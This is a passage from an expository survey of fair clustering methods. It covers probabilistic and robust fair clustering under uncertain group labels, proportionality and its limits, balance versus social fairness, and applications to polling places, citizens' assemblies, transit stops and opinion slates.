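An organization that has no record of an attribute may try to estimate it. Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, assume that the algorithm knows, for each person v and group i, the probability p_i(v) that v belongs to i. They replace the number of group members in a cluster C with the expected number:

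β_i · |C| ≤ Σ p_i(v) ≤ α_i · |C|, where the sum runs over everyone in C.

For example, if four people in a cluster of ten each have a 0.9 probability of being a woman and the other six each have a 0.2 probability, the expected number of women is 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8. This is 48% of the cluster, which satisfies bounds of 40% and 60%.

The algorithm follows the three steps of Bera and colleagues but rounds differently. When clusters are merged, expected group counts add up just as actual counts do, so the earlier ρ + 2 bound on the clustering objective still holds, where ρ is again the approximation factor of the colorblind algorithm.

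For two groups, the rounding step sorts the people assigned to a center, wholly or in part, by their probability of being a woman. It then divides the list into slots that each hold fractions adding up to one person, and a minimum-cost flow puts one whole person in each slot. Suppose a center receives half of each of four people, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The first slot holds half of each of the first two people, and the second holds half of each of the other two. The expected number of women is 1.1 before rounding and between 0.9 and 1.3 afterwards.

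The change in each slot is at most the difference between its highest and lowest probabilities. The slots cover successive ranges between 0 and 1, so these differences add up to at most 1, no matter how large the cluster is. Esmaeili and colleagues therefore state that the violation is at most one person. Measured against the final cluster size, the violation stays below 2, as with the rounding by Bercea and colleagues.

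With three or more groups, no single order works for all of them. The algorithm instead draws a group at random for each person from their probabilities and treats that group as known. This works only if every cluster is large enough that its group counts are close to their expected values, so the algorithm has to enforce a minimum cluster size and may need to close some centers. Trying every combination of centers to close takes up to 2^k runs for k clusters, or about 1,000 for ten clusters. The conference version of the paper stated that polynomial time was enough, but a later version corrected this.

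The slot method can also balance a numerical attribute without dividing it into categories, by keeping each cluster's average within bounds. In a cluster of 100 people aged 20 to 80, rounding shifts the average age by about a year at most. But bounding the average is a weak requirement, because a cluster split equally between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds has the same average age as one made up entirely of 50-year-olds.

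### Why uncertainty makes fairness look cheap

Esmaeili and colleagues tested the two-group method on 4,521 bank clients. They assumed that each client's recorded marital status was correct with probability 70% or 80%. Colorblind clustering missed the bounds by up to 25 expected members, while their algorithm missed them by less than one and raised the k-means objective by at most 2%.

The price of fairness fell as the labels became less accurate. It disappeared at 50% accuracy, because every client then had the same probability of being married, so every possible clustering met the bounds in expectation. A low measured price of fairness may therefore only mean that the organization knows little about its clients.

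A simpler approach is to put each person in their most likely group and run an ordinary fair clustering algorithm. In the tests, this also kept fairness violations small, but the clustering objective was much worse. It can also make the problem unsolvable. If each person has a 0.51 probability of being a woman, the rule labels everyone a woman, and no cluster can meet a requirement to be about half male.

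### Expected balance without actual balance

Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, give an example of 14 points that are each red or blue with probability 1/2. If an algorithm divides them into two clusters of seven, each cluster has an expected 3.5 red points and is perfectly balanced in expectation. But one cluster may be entirely red and the other entirely blue, so that the actual balance is 0.

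The chance of this depends on whether the points' colors are independent, which cannot be determined from the probabilities for individual points. The table shows the chance that women's actual share of a cluster is outside 40% to 60% if each member has a probability of 1/2 of being a woman.

| Cluster size | Members' sexes independent | All members of the same sex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 100% |
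| 100 | 3.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a billion | 100% |

If people's sexes are independent of one another, the actual balance of a large cluster is likely to be close to its estimated balance. In practice, they may not be independent. Suppose a model estimates sex from occupation alone and gives everyone in an evenly mixed occupation a probability of 1/2. If the women in it mostly work part-time and the men full-time, clustering by income will separate them. The bank will end up with a mostly female segment and a mostly male one, but both will look balanced according to the model's probabilities.

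Dickerson and colleagues therefore criticize the probabilistic approach for giving a weak guarantee despite its strong assumption that the probabilities are completely known. Esmaeili and colleagues themselves warn that a model that estimates group membership may be biased and pass its bias on to the clusters.

### A limit on the number of wrong labels

Duppala and colleagues replace the probabilities with at most two numbers per group: how many of its members may be mislabeled as belonging to other groups, and how many people from other groups may be mislabeled as belonging to it. Separate numbers are useful because people may misreport their group if another seems more favorable, and because some groups' records may contain more errors than others'. The clustering must stay within its fairness bounds no matter which labels are wrong, up to these limits.

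The number of possible sets of wrong labels is astronomical, but for each cluster and group it is enough to check the two worst cases. If m⁺ is the number of members a group may be missing, and m⁻ the number of people wrongly included in it, every cluster must satisfy

recorded members + m⁺ ≤ α_i · |C| and recorded members − m⁻ ≥ β_i · |C|.

All the errors could be in the same cluster, so every cluster must meet the bounds even if it contains all of them. Suppose half of the bank's 100,000 applicants are women, the bounds are 40% and 60%, and the data may list up to 1,000 women as men and up to 1,000 men as women. The number of recorded women in a segment C must then be at least 0.4 · |C| + 1,000 and at most 0.6 · |C| − 1,000. Both limits can be met only if 2,000 ≤ 0.2 · |C|, so every segment needs at least 10,000 people. The bank can have ten segments only if each has exactly 10,000 people,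 half of them recorded as women. If the limits on errors double to 2,000, it can have at most five.

The algorithm is for k-center and works with a trial radius R:

1. Make any remaining person a center, and remove everyone within 2R of it. Repeat until nobody is left.
2. Use a linear program to look for a fractional assignment that sends nobody farther than 3R and meets the stricter bounds.
3. Find the smallest R for which there are at most k centers and an assignment exists, then round the assignment with a flow algorithm.

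If R is at least the optimal radius, no two of these centers can belong to the same optimal cluster, because they are more than 2R apart. The proof assigns each optimal cluster as a whole to a chosen center inside it or, if it contains none, to a chosen center within 2R of the cluster's own center. Each point is then at most 3R from its assigned center, every chosen center gets at least one complete cluster, and merging clusters preserves the margins. The approximation factor is therefore 3. Rounding can push a group's share outside its bounds by at most 2 divided by the sum of all the m⁻, or 0.1 percentage points for the bank with 1,000 possible errors in each direction.

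On three public datasets with ten centers, the robust algorithm's violations were at most 0.1 percentage points, while those of two earlier fair algorithms reached 60 points. Some of the earlier algorithms' clusters could turn out to contain no members of a group. These comparisons assume the most harmful errors for the method of Bera and colleagues and, for the probabilistic method, errors that affect all of a group's members in a cluster at once, so typical errors would do less damage. The robust algorithm also had a higher clustering cost, which increased with the number of possible errors because the algorithm had to open fewer centers.

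Another approach keeps the probabilities but estimates the unknown labels along with the clusters. *Fair Clustering via Hierarchical Fair-Dirichlet Process* (2023) does this by redrawing the labels at random in each round of fitting a statistical model. In simulations with labels that were 70% to 90% accurate, its clusters were substantially fairer than those from probabilistic fair clustering.

### Altered and missing labels

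Wrong labels can also harm people whose own labels are correct. If the data list a man as a woman, he takes up a woman's place in his segment, which then has one man too many. In *Robust Fair Clustering*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage someone could do by deliberately changing labels. They altered 15% of the labels and measured balance among the remaining data points.

Deliberate changes reduced the balance achieved by KFC and the tree-based fairlet method by at least half, and in one case to zero. Random changes usually did less damage, but on one dataset they also reduced the fairlet method's balance to zero. Clustering quality often changed little, so an organization that monitors only quality could miss the loss of balance.

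These tests used images, and the protected groups were the images' sources, so the size of the effect may differ for data about people. Chhabra and colleagues also developed a clustering method that was far more resistant to such changes in their tests, but Duppala and colleagues object that it has no proven guarantee.

If an organization does not know someone's group, leaving the label blank may be better than guessing. *FairSplit* (2026) tested this for classification, using a method that tries to equalize how often two groups get a positive prediction. Ordinary training left a 53-point gap between the two groups.

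| Share of labels affected | Gap with missing labels | Gap with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 28 |
| 30% | 28 | 53 |
| 50% | 37 | 54 |

The method had no benefit when 30% of the labels were flipped, but it still nearly halved the gap when 30% were missing. This result may not apply to clustering, because fairness training for a classifier can leave out unlabeled people, whereas a clustering algorithm has to put everyone in a cluster.

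### What proportionality protects without the attribute

Proportionality avoids all of these problems, which Chen and colleagues present as an advantage. In their example of three parks, one of the dense urban districts might be home to a racial minority, and proportionality would guarantee it a park even if the planners had no data on race. The guarantee works because the district has a third of the population, its residents live close together, and distance measures what they care about. If any of these conditions fails, a group may get no protection.

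The first condition is that the group must be large enough to claim a center. With ten segments, that takes 10,000 of the bank's 100,000 applicants, and a minority of 5% has only 5,000. Even if all 5,000 had identical finances, unlike anyone else's, an exactly proportional clustering could leave them arbitrarily far from every center. The bank would need 20 segments before they could claim one, and 100 for a minority of 1%. Individual fairness does not help either, because the smallest ball around any of them that contains 10,000 people must include at least 5,000 outsiders, so it may be huge.

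A large group may also get no center of its own if its members are dispersed. Suppose ten distant towns have 10,000 people each. In every town, 8,000 people from the majority live at the center and 2,000 from a minority live two kilometers away. A city planner with ten parks puts one at the center of each town. This is exactly proportional, because nobody in the majority can get any closer to a park, and a new park would be closer for minority members from at most one town. The minority has 20,000 members, twice the number needed to claim a park, but they all live two kilometers from the nearest one.

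Finally, proportionality is measured with whatever distance the organization chooses, even if that measure is biased. Suppose 50 women and 50 men are equally likely to repay a loan, but a biased credit score gives each woman 40 points and each man 60. With two segments, centers at 40 and 60 put everyone at distance zero from a center. No coalition can object, and an audit would find the clustering exactly proportional, although the women get the offer meant for riskier borrowers.

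A method that needs no group labels still depends on accurate data, and Dickerson and colleagues point out that people may misreport their finances as well as their locations. An organization can run a proportional algorithm without knowing anyone's group, but it needs that information to check whether women or a minority ended up farther from their centers than everyone else.

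## How the two notions combine and what they do for people

An organization that knows everyone's group may want both balance and proportionality. To compare the two, suppose three red people live at 0 and three blue people live at D, and every center must be at 0 or D. With k = 2, any three of the six people can claim a center.

Centers at 0 and D are proportional and have a k-median cost of 0, but the resulting clusters have a balance of 0. In any clustering with balance 1, half of each cluster's members are D away from its center, so the cost is 3D.

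### Nearest center or assigned center

Chen and colleagues' definition counts only the distance to the nearest center. A planner could therefore put centers at 0 and D, assign one person of each color to the center at 0 and the other four people to the center at D, and correctly call the result proportional and balanced, even though three people are assigned to a center D away from them. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) uses the distance to the assigned center instead.

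By this stricter measure, the planner's clustering is still proportional. Only two red people and one blue person are assigned to a distant center. The red people would gain from a center at 0 and the blue person from a center at D, so no three people would gain from the same center.

With k = 3, two people are enough to claim a center. Every balanced clustering still leaves three people D away, and at least two of them have the same color. Those two could reduce their distance to zero by switching to a center at their own location, so no balanced clustering is ρ-proportional for any ρ.

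Dickerson and colleagues prove that such conflicts can occur for every k of at least 5, even if the group-balance constraint allows some violation. In their example, half of the people are red and live close together, and the other half are blue and live far away. At least half of the population must be assigned to centers on one side, say the blue one. If the clusters are balanced, half of these people are red. They make up at least a quarter of the population, which is more than n/k people, and a center among the red homes would be much closer for all of them. For 100,000 people and ten clusters, the conflict persists even if each color may miss its bounds by 1,499 people per cluster.

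Individual fairness can conflict with balance even for k = 2. In the six-person example, for each person, the smallest ball centered on them that contains three people has radius zero. Individual fairness therefore entitles everyone to a center at distance zero, which a balanced clustering cannot provide.

These are worst cases, in which the groups live entirely apart. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 critique of the field that such results may be too pessimistic for real data.

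### Socially fair clustering

Socially fair clustering compares the groups' average costs and minimizes the highest one. For k-median, it chooses the centers that minimize

max over groups h of (1/n_h) · Σ d(x, φ(x)),

where n_h is the size of group h and the sum runs over its members. For k-means, squared distances replace distances. Everyone goes to the nearest center, and nothing limits who may share a cluster, but the algorithm has to know everyone's group.

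Suppose eight blue people live at 0 and two red people at 10, and there is one center. The best k-median center is at 0, where the average distance is 0 for the blue group and 10 for the red group. The socially fair center is at 5, where both averages are 5. Moving the center from 0 to 5 raises the total distance from 20 to 50.

In the earlier six-person example, placing centers at 0 and D gives both groups an average cost of zero, which is the socially fair optimum. Any balanced clustering gives at least one group a positive average cost, so it is not within any finite factor of that optimum. Dickerson and colleagues' examples for social and individual fairness, with ten clusters and 100,000 people, still work if each color may miss its bounds by as many as 4,999 people per cluster.

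### Quotas on the centers

When centers are people or items that represent a cluster, it can matter which groups they come from. Center quotas set a minimum and a maximum number of centers from each group. *Parameterized and Streaming Algorithms for Euclidean Fair k-Center Clustering* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of limiting the number of old messages in a digest of a user's feed and keeping a mix of genres in movie recommendations. For k-center with quotas, the best polynomial-time algorithm for general metrics has an approximation factor of 3. Lin and colleagues reach 2.414 in Euclidean space, but their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with k.

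Quotas can also conflict with distance-based notions of fairness. Suppose twelve people live in three distant villages and k = 3. Two villages have four blue residents each, and the third has two red and two green. If each color must supply one center, the red and green centers are both in the third village, and one of the blue villages gets none. Its four residents are exactly enough to claim a center, so the result is not proportional. It is not individually or socially fair either, because one center per village would have put everyone at distance zero.

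Balance and center quotas are compatible. Dickerson and colleagues start from a balanced k-center clustering with radius R. If every group's lower bound is above zero, each cluster contains someone from every group, so the algorithm can choose new centers from the required groups within the existing clusters. Each person and their new center are both within R of the old center, so they are at most 2R apart.

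If the quotas require more centers than there are clusters, the algorithm splits some clusters. It deals out one color at a time, like cards, and starts each color where the leftovers of the previous one ended. With 15 blue, 14 red and 9 green people and four new centers, the result is:

| | Center 1 | Center 2 | Center 3 | Center 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Red | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
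| Green | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Since both the totals and the counts of each color are as even as possible, the split violates the group-balance constraint by at most two people.

Adding quotas to a balanced clustering therefore at most doubles the radius, but balancing a clustering that meets its quotas can increase the radius without limit. In the six-person example, centers at 0 and D meet a quota of one red and one blue center with a radius of 0, and balancing the clusters raises the radius to D.

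An algorithm for both constraints also has to assign at least one person to every center. Otherwise it could meet the quota by choosing a blue center but assign everyone to a red one.

In tests on 20,000 census records, the colorblind algorithm and the balance-only algorithm each missed a quota by one center. The combined algorithms met the quotas with about the same clustering cost as the balance-only algorithm. Adding quotas to a balanced clustering took less than 1% of the time needed to compute that clustering.

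For k-center with both constraints, Dickerson and colleagues achieve an approximation factor of 8 with a violation of at most 3. Hennes and Hillebrand (2026), in *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, reduce the factor to 4 and the maximum violation to 2. They compute centers that meet the quotas and, separately, a balanced fractional clustering, then reassign people from the fractional clustering's centers to the centers that meet the quotas, so that no center is left empty. They also prove the first polynomial-time constant-factor approximations for the other two problems, with factors of 10.081 for k-median and about 325 for k-means.

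Hennes and Hillebrand note that their method can also combine balance with individual fairness. Their version of individual fairness applies only to the set of centers, so this does not contradict the impossibility result. Everyone has a chosen center nearby, but balance may require assigning a person to a different one.

### When balance makes both groups worse off

In the 2024 critique, Dickerson and colleagues object that researchers rarely ask whether a fair clustering benefits anyone. They propose measuring each person's utility, which depends on the distance to their assigned center and on what their cluster receives. For example, one cluster may get a better school than another, or see ads for better-paid jobs. What a cluster receives can also depend on its members, for instance if students benefit from a diverse school.

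In one of their examples, a person's utility is

(3r − distance to the center) + 3r · (balance of the cluster),

so being in a perfectly mixed cluster is worth a trip of length 3r. Applying this formula to the six-person example, suppose the centers are schools at 0 and D and r is one kilometer. The balanced clustering sends one child of each color to the school at 0 and the other four to the school at D.

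| Average utility | Separate schools | Balanced, D = 2 km | Balanced, D = 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red children | 3 | 4.67 | −0.67 |
| Blue children | 3 | 5.33 | 2.67 |

Mixing benefits both groups if the schools are two kilometers apart, but leaves both worse off if they are ten kilometers apart, even though balance was meant to help at least one of them. Dickerson and colleagues point out that this could easily happen with real schools, because race often correlates with where people live.

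The red children also lose more than the blue ones, because two of them travel and only one blue child does. If both schools were at 0, all three blue children would travel and no red child would. The total distance would still be 3D, so the price of fairness does not measure how the loss is divided between the groups. According to Dickerson and colleagues, researchers rarely report the increase in cost for each group.

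A better rule might mix the groups only where this requires little travel. Dickerson and colleagues give an example with two regions, where mixing requires long trips in one and only short trips in the other. The table uses the same formula, with r = 1. The first two rows are upper bounds on average utility, and the last is a lower bound.

| Clustering | Long trips | Short trips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
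| Balanced everywhere | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Socially fair, no mixing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest utility for the worse-off group | 2 | 4 | 3 |

To use such a rule, someone has to decide how much extra travel a mixed cluster is worth. A planner who sets a minimum balance makes a similar judgment but doesn't state it as a distance.

### False outliers and unsuitable data

Balance can also cause errors when analysts use the clusters in further analysis. A common way to find outliers is to flag the points farthest from their centers. In the balanced clustering of the six people, this would flag three people, even though each lives at the same place as two others. If most of the people assigned to distant centers belong to one group, the method will flag that group disproportionately.

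Measuring the distance to the nearest center instead does not always help, because a fair algorithm may choose different centers. If both centers in the example are at 0, all three blue people look like outliers under either measure. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that analysts could use a colorblind clustering for this task.

Balancing also undermines fitting a simple prediction model to each cluster. Such models work when the members of a cluster are similar, but balancing may group together people for whom the same attributes predict different outcomes. Dickerson and colleagues construct an example in which one straight dividing line per cluster classifies everyone correctly after colorblind clustering but not after balancing.

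They object to the diabetes records that Chierichetti and colleagues and Backurs and colleagues used, because balance may be the wrong goal for medical data. If a disease develops differently in women and men, a doctor would want the clusters to show this, and forcing every cluster to mix the sexes could hide it. The records remain useful for measuring an algorithm's speed or clustering cost, but they are not evidence that balance helps patients.

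### When the composition of a cluster matters

Defenders of balance can reply that distance is often only part of what people care about. The critique's own formula adds utility for mixed clusters, and at two kilometers the balanced schools are better for both groups. Dickerson and colleagues agree that a more diverse assignment to schools would be preferable, other things being equal. Hennes and Hillebrand note that a range of opinions and life experiences can be useful in workplaces, and that mixing voting groups can prevent manipulation such as gerrymandering.

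Balance can also be justified when clusters receive very different benefits. If a bank offers its best loan to one segment, proportionality doesn't ensure that women are in it. Balance gives them a share of that segment, which may benefit them more than having a center that closely matches their finances.

The critique proves that balance can do harm but doesn't establish how often it does. On several real datasets, balance raised the clustering cost by only a few percent. This is weak evidence that balance helps people, because the experiments didn't measure what people gained or lost. The case for balance is strongest when people value the mix itself and the groups are not far apart. An organization that is unsure how far apart the groups are can limit the clustering cost, as Esmaeili and colleagues propose, and accept less balance.

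### Polling places in Florida and North Carolina

Dickerson and colleagues cite *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), a study of polling places, as a rare example of a detailed application. Abbasi and colleagues used socially fair k-median rather than balance or proportionality, and took racial groups from the voter rolls. They analyzed the 2020 election using the addresses of 11.8 million voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina.

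White voters in Florida had the longest average trip to the polls in miles. But many people in rural areas are used to traveling farther, so Abbasi and colleagues also divided each voter's distance to the polls by the distance to the nearest school or library. By this relative measure, white voters had the shortest trips in Florida, and Hispanic and Black voters had the longest. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this measure, which is that a distant polling place looks less unusual if the neighborhood also lacks schools and libraries.

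They then let an algorithm choose new sites from the existing polling places, schools and libraries. Solving the linear program for millions of voters would have taken too long, so they first built a coreset for each racial group, a small weighted sample whose cost is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the group's cost for every possible choice of centers. Because this is true of each group, it is also true of the highest group average, which the algorithm minimizes.

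| Voters | Average miles, 2020 | Average miles, new sites | Median relative distance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, white | 1.26 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Florida, Black | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| North Carolina, white | 1.69 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| North Carolina, Black | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| North Carolina, American Indian | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

With the new sites, the median relative distance was 1 for every racial group in both states, so the median voter traveled only as far as the nearest school or library. In Glades County, Florida, the gap between the groups with the longest and shortest median trips fell from 6.26 miles to 1.21.

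The main comparison is with the actual polling places, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the fairness objective. Distances fell for all of these groups, but ordinary k-median might have achieved much of this reduction too.

Shorter trips could also lead to longer lines at popular sites. Another version of the algorithm caps the number of voters per site and opens more sites where needed. A cap of 1.5 times the 2020 average required 690 additional sites in Florida and 432 in North Carolina. A cap of 1.9 times the average required 276 and 207.

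All of these results come from simulations, and Abbasi and colleagues do not report that any election has used the new sites. Their algorithms assume that any voter can go to any site, but both states assign voters to a polling place by precinct. They also note that universal voting by mail might reduce the disparities more than better locations would.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ebadian and Micha (2024) report in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that more than 40 organizations in over 25 countries have been setting up such assemblies. The simplest method, a uniform draw, gives each of n people the same chance, k/n, of getting one of the k seats. Panels drawn this way match the population on average, but an individual panel may not.

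Suppose 1,000 people belong to ten groups of 100 with very different backgrounds, and the panel has ten seats. Each group is just large enough to claim a seat. If the panel is drawn uniformly at random, every group gets a seat only about once in 2,600 draws.

Organizers often correct for this with quotas for attributes such as sex, age and education. But quotas for each attribute separately may still leave out high-income Black women, for example, and there can be more combinations of attributes than seats. Ebadian and Micha instead measure how similar people are across all the attributes and apply proportionality to these distances. Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, keeps everyone's chances equal:

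1. Grow balls around people, as in Greedy Capture, until one contains n/k people who are still available.
2. Give each of these people a chance of k/n to fill one seat, so that their chances add up to 1, and remove them.
3. Repeat until all the seats have a group, then draw one member from each group.

If n/k is not a whole number, the algorithm can divide a person's chance between two groups. It then uses Birkhoff's decomposition to turn the chances into a lottery over complete panels. Unlike in Greedy Capture, a ball stops growing once its group is full, so one representative cannot take the place of several in a dense part of the population. In the example with ten groups, every panel has one member from each.

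Ebadian and Micha, like Kellerhals and Peters, judge a panel by each person's distance to the q-th nearest panel member. Suppose a 40-year-old wants at least two people of a similar age on a panel of four. A panel aged 20, 40, 40 and 60 has the same average age difference from this person as one aged 30, 30, 50 and 50, but only the first has two members of the same age as this person. With q = 2, the distance is 0 for the first panel and 10 for the second.

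FairGreedyCapture guarantees a proportionality factor of 6 for every q at once. No method that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below 2. For nearly all values of q, a uniform draw doesn't guarantee any finite factor.

In experiments with two demographic datasets, the uniform draw did about as well as FairGreedyCapture when q was large. When q was small and people formed tight groups, the uniform draw's factor was often unbounded. The draw did well when people were more evenly spread out, so whether an organizer needs the more complicated FairGreedyCapture depends on the population.

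These experiments were simulations. In real assemblies, few people agree to take part, and highly educated people are more likely to volunteer, so the pool is usually unrepresentative. Flanigan and colleagues designed a method for such pools that meets quotas while giving the volunteer least likely to be selected the highest possible chance. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) reports that organizers used this work to select Germany's citizens' assembly on nutrition. The selection used quotas rather than proportional clustering.

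Some citizens' assemblies, such as the Ostbelgien Model in Belgium, are permanent and regularly replace their members by lot (*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, 2026). A group with 5% of the population is too small to claim a seat on a panel of ten, but its share adds up to one seat over two panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) extends the model of Ebadian and Micha to a series of panels and examines whether small groups can get seats over time while every large group is represented on each panel.

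### Transit stops and slates of opinions

Transit stops differ from parks because passengers need a stop at both ends of their trip. *Fair Transit Stop Placement* (Aziz, Gai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each person's trip by adding the walk at each end to the ride between stops. Suppose someone lives at 0 and works at 10. With stops at 1 and 9 and a ride that counts as two units of walking, the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Without the stop at 9, the stop at 1 doesn't help with this trip.

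Ordinary clustering algorithms do not account for the ride between transit stops. Aziz and colleagues study to what extent fair clustering algorithms can still guarantee proportional results for transit stops in general metrics. Earlier work studied stops along a single line, which leaves out much of the complexity of real networks.

Centers can also be pieces of text. Cookson and colleagues give the example of a moderator who has time for only k of an audience's questions. Language models can turn each question into a point, so questions with similar meanings are close together. If 300 people submit questions and the moderator can ask ten, any 30 people with similar questions are entitled to one of the ten.

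*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to slates of responses to a prompt. Each person's preferences for that prompt and each candidate response are points in the same space. The slate has to satisfy mPJR+, so if 40 of 100 people have similar views and the slate has five responses, at least two responses must each be close to at least one of those 40. A variant of the budget algorithm by Aziz and colleagues guarantees this. Kraiczy and colleagues give examples in which k-means does not, even a version that balances cluster sizes.

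Cookson and colleagues list placing transit stops and choosing slates of opinions among the problems that proportional clustering has inspired or can model, but they mention no deployment for either. For slates, the guarantee's value depends on how well the distances between points reflect differences in opinion. If a language model places two opposing opinions close together because they use similar words, a response that expresses one will count as representing people who hold the other.
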